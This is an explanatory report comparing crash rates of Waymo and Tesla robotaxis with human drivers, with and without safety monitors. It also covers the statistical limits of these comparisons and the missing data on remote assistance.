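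An earlier attempt at a national framework, the SELF DRIVE Act, passed the House of Representatives in September 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have given NHTSA responsibility for the design and performance of automated vehicles and limited the states' power to set their own standards.

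## Crash rates with and without a person on board

The most direct way to measure how many crashes safety drivers prevent would be to run the same software on the same roads with and without them and compare crashes per mile. Companies have little reason to do this, because cars without safety drivers would put the public at risk while the software still makes frequent dangerous errors, and safety drivers become an unnecessary expense once the software is good enough to drive alone.

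Driverless cars therefore usually run newer software than the supervised cars that came before them. Similar crash rates would not show that safety drivers made no difference, because the software may have improved enough to make up for their absence.

When a fleet stops carrying safety drivers, the roads it drives on often change too. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a San Francisco fleet that began testing in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet drove more in dense areas, and the human crash rate on its mix of roads was over 30% above the county average. This change could raise a fleet's crash rate per mile even if its software and supervision stayed the same.

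In late 2026, Waymo and Tesla each had some cars with a person on board and some without, but on different roads. Waymo kept specialists in its test cars on California's freeways but not in its cars on ordinary streets. Tesla still had an employee in each car in the San Francisco Bay Area after removing monitors from most of its other operations, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

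A fair trial would also have to be large. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars. If safety drivers prevented half of those crashes, the cars with safety drivers and the cars without them would each have to drive about 36 million miles for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an average of 15 miles per hour, the safety drivers would spend 2.4 million hours in the cars.

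### The nearest evidence

In 2023, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims from 3.8 million driverless miles and about 35 million miles with a specialist at the wheel. Cars were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so a difference in claims could also come from the software or the roads. The driverless sample was also small. Even with no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, the true rate could have been as high as one every 1.3 million miles.

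Teoh and colleagues' data allow a different comparison that doesn't need the mileage of the supervised cars. They read the companies' crash reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged that 89 Waymo crashes were serious enough that a reasonable person might have called the police. Nobody was in the driving seat in 64 of these. A safety driver was on board in the other 25, except possibly one in which the type of operator was unknown.

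Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64 driverless crashes but to none of the 25 with a safety driver. If safety drivers made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in their favour only about 3% of the time. The result fits Waymo's replays of its Phoenix driving, in which safety drivers prevented few rear-end contacts but most other contacts.

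This suggests that safety drivers prevent crashes their own car would have caused. We can't tell how many from these figures, because they are shares of crashes rather than rates per mile. The supervised cars may also have driven on different streets, and the judgements about who contributed to each crash depend on the companies' own descriptions.

### Waymo's driverless record

To compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways.

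| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction is still about 67% when the human rates are weighted by Waymo's mileage in each of the four areas, which corrects for Waymo and human drivers splitting their miles differently. The Austin figure is very uncertain because it is based on two crashes, which are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

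Waymo's own figures cover a much longer distance: 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) gives the injury crash rates as 0.42 per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for human drivers. That is about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles for Waymo and one every 270,000 miles for human drivers.

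The human rate includes an estimate of crashes that people never reported to the police. Clubic puts this correction at 32%. Without it, Waymo's reduction would still be roughly 75%, instead of 82%.

Waymo's own crash rate also depends on how crashes are counted. In Phoenix, the company counts 0.58 injury crashes per million miles, according to tucson.com's *Data* (2026), more than twice the 0.25 in the independent count by Teoh and colleagues. The counts cover different periods, but they probably differ mainly because Teoh and colleagues left out injuries too slight for most people to call the police.

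Empty cars account for part of the difference in injuries. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 were without a passenger. A crash between an empty car and a parked one can hardly injure anyone. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 81% of crashes involving empty Waymos caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was inside. The 68% reduction avoids this problem because it covers crashes with and without injuries.

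Some critics object that the average human-driven car is older and that some drivers are distracted. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they argue that such comparisons mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This could largely explain why Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often. It explains the 61% reduction in side-on and angled crashes less well, because a car can't avoid many of those just by braking for what is in front of it.

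For Waymo's cars on city streets, the IIHS study in July considerably weakened the view that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. David Zipper of MIT wrote this in early 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. Neither the IIHS study nor Waymo's comparison covers freeways, where the cars drove into work zones.

Both sets of results show that Waymo's cars can operate without a safety driver and still crash less often than human drivers do. Because the results cover the whole operation, including remote assistance, they don't show how often the cars would crash without that assistance.

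### Tesla's 14 crashes with monitors on board

Tesla's robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in Austin between the service's launch in June 2025 and January 2026, two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). The cars had driven an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, or about one crash every 57,000 miles. Employees with a stop switch were on board for nearly all of those miles, because Tesla only began removing them on 22 January.

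If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. For a count of 14, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 7.7 to 23.5. Dividing 800,000 miles by these figures gives one crash every 34,000 to 105,000 miles.

That range accounts for chance but not for errors in the mileage, which journalists had to estimate. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, starts from about 700,000 miles by November 2025 and projects the total forward. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* puts the November figure at about 500,000, based on a chart in Tesla's earnings report. If the January total was 600,000, the cars crashed once every 43,000 miles.

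The crashes also varied widely in severity. Gioino lists a Tesla that reversed into a fixed object at 1 mile per hour, a collision between a bus and a stationary Tesla, and a Tesla that hit a fixed object at 17 miles per hour. Tesla also redacted the details that would show who had caused each crash. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) notes that Tesla originally reported only property damage from a July 2025 crash, then updated the report five months later to add that someone had gone to hospital.

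Whether 57,000 miles per crash is bad depends heavily on which human crashes it is compared with. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) gives rates from a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of 3,500 American drivers, so the rates include bumps that nobody reported.

| Human crashes counted | Miles per human crash | Tesla's crash rate compared with this |
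|---|---|---|
| All crashes off freeways, including minor ones (Goodall) | 31,000 | About half |
| Crashes off freeways serious enough to report to police (Goodall) | 129,000 | 2.3 times |
| Tesla's estimate for minor collisions (Gioino) | 229,000 | 4 times |
| Police-reported crashes in Austin, off freeways (Teoh and colleagues) | 287,000 | 5 times |
| Police-reported crashes nationally (Gioino) | 500,000 | 9 times |

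The last comparison, which several news outlets used, is misleading. It compares crashes that Tesla had to report, even those at low speed, with crashes that people thought worth reporting to the police. The national average also includes freeways, where people crash less often per mile.

Tesla's own benchmark doesn't match either. According to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, Tesla defines a collision as an impact that sets off an airbag or changes a car's speed by at least 8 kilometres per hour (about 5 miles per hour), so reversing into a post at 1 mile per hour would not count.

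A fairer comparison would count only the Tesla crashes that a person would have reported. Teoh and colleagues judged that 22% of automated vehicle crashes were of this kind. At that share, Tesla would have had about three such crashes, or one every 270,000 miles, which is close to the human rate for Austin. But the 22% comes from crashes reported before June 2025, when companies still had to report lighter contacts, so the true share for Tesla is probably higher. If it were 50%, Tesla would have had such crashes about two and a half times as often as Austin's drivers.

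Tesla is also hard to rank against Waymo. Jacobs calculates in *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin* that Waymo reported one crash every 98,600 miles, which is within the range for Tesla. Waymo's total includes many contacts from years when reporting rules were stricter, so the real gap may be larger. Waymo says that 43% of its reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour, and that it cannot reliably estimate how often human drivers have such bumps.

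None of these comparisons shows how useful Tesla's monitors were, because the crash count leaves out the crashes the monitors prevented, as it does for Avride's operators. Jacobs notes that Tesla had not said how often its monitors intervened.

### After Tesla removed the monitors

By late 2026, Tesla had enough driverless miles to attempt a before-and-after comparison. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September, and 19 crashes with monitors on board since the service began. The table combines the monthly crash counts with the mileage totals Tesla announced, though their dates don't line up exactly.

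| Period | Miles | Crashes | Miles per crash | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 800,000 (estimated) | 14 | 57,000 | 34,000–105,000 |
| Driverless, to late July | 380,000 | 9 | 42,000 | 22,000–92,000 |
| Driverless, late July to early September | 620,000 | 9 | 69,000 | 36,000–151,000 |
| Driverless, rest of September | Nearly 1 million | 6 | About 160,000 | 77,000–450,000 |

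Overall, the cars with monitors crashed about 1.5 times as often per mile as the driverless cars. But with so few crashes, their true rate could be anywhere from 25% lower to almost three times as high. Even a clear difference would not show that monitors make cars less safe, because Tesla had also updated its software, added cities in Texas and Florida, and introduced the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel.

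The five later crashes with monitors can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because Tesla hasn't published the miles its cars drove with monitors after January. AutoGuide reports that a monitor was on board in the August crash in which a Cybercab drove into a flooded pothole. If Motorhead's count of 24 driverless crashes includes that one, the total should be 23.

Driverless crashes rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September, which Motorhead describes as a surge. Mileage rose faster, so the crash rate seems to have fallen, although the ranges overlap.

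Tesla's head of AI software gave a more favourable account of its driverless record in July, claiming 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident and saying that the reported incidents involved other vehicles hitting stationary Teslas, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. That description doesn't fit the crash in Houston in May, when a Tesla under remote control hit a tree stump.

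Tesla's safety report covers 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that its robotaxis injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. The company estimates that over the same distance human drivers would have had 9.1 collisions that caused injury, 4.1 that set off an airbag and 0.52 with a pedestrian or cyclist.

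Zero injuries would be strong evidence if a fair human benchmark predicted nine, since chance alone would produce that result about once in 9,000 tries. But Tesla counts an injury only if its car made the first contact, so it left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. That exclusion may be reasonable for judging fault, but the human benchmark would have to leave out the same type of crash.

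The other two zeros are less informative. Human drivers would also have a 59% chance of hitting no pedestrians or cyclists over that distance. Tesla's cars tend to crash at very low speeds, so their airbags are unlikely to go off. Across all 43 of the company's robotaxi crash reports, with and without monitors, the median speed before the crash was 1 mile per hour and the highest was 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026).

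### How many miles a comparison of deaths needs

Deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive for years without showing whether it prevents them. Scanlon and colleagues put the American rate for 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had the same rate, then:

chance of no deaths = e^(−1.20 × miles ÷ 100 million)

The chance that a fleet with the human death rate would have no deaths falls to 5% at about 250 million miles. A fleet would therefore have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human one. A single death would raise the required distance to about 395 million miles. Goodall cites a similar calculation by Kalra and Paddock, who found that 100 vehicles would have to drive non-stop for 12.5 years to demonstrate a fatal crash rate equal to the national average.

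Waymo's cars have now driven more than 250 million miles and have been involved in a fatal crash. Tucson.com reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo apparently did little to cause the death, but the national death rate also includes deaths that a driver involved did nothing to cause.

Whether Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers also depends on the human benchmark. On city streets in the IIHS study, 2.2 human-driven vehicles were involved in a fatal crash for every 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would have produced about six involvements. One involvement would be few enough to conclude with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower, but two would be slightly too many. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal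 crashes separately.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a difference in their rate can be detected sooner. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with 58 expected from its benchmark. If the benchmark is right, that is a reduction of at least 85%, even allowing for chance in such a small count.

Measuring how many deaths safety drivers prevent would take far longer than comparing a fleet's death rate with that of human drivers. If driverless cars had the average human death rate and safety drivers halved it, a trial would need about 3.8 billion miles with safety drivers and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, each half of the trial would take about 18 years, and the software would keep changing in that time.

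### The missing data on remote assistance

For remote assistance, there isn't even a rough comparison with and without the person, since Waymo's agents were available throughout the driverless miles. An estimate of the harm from wrong advice would need four figures:

crashes caused by advice = requests × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers the car follows × chance that following one causes a crash

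Measuring the benefit of remote help requires a separate estimate of how often cars would have crashed if their requests had gone unanswered. Companies could estimate this by replaying the requests in simulation, as Waymo did for its safety drivers' takeovers. None of the figures needed to compare the benefits of remote help with its risks is public.

Federal crash reports can't show whether remote staff make crashes more or less serious. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 37% of the crashes recorded with a remote operator or assistant were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 17% of those recorded with no operator. However, every crash in the first group involved a Cruise car and every crash in the second a Waymo. Waymo uses remote assistance too, so the difference reflects the two companies' cars, roads and ways of filling in the form.

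Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless driving, driving supervised from inside the car, and driving supervised remotely. Researchers could then calculate a crash rate for each arrangement, though the driverless miles would still combine trips with and without an agent's help.

Waymo could measure part of the effect of remote assistance with a small experiment. It could randomly skip some of the optional checks that its cars request, limited to those where a mistake would be unlikely to hurt anyone, and compare hard braking, blocked lanes and traffic violations with and without the agent's answer. Both groups would have the same software and the same roads, unlike in any comparison of safety drivers so far. The results would not cover requests sent because a car is stuck, or dangers that the cars never detect.
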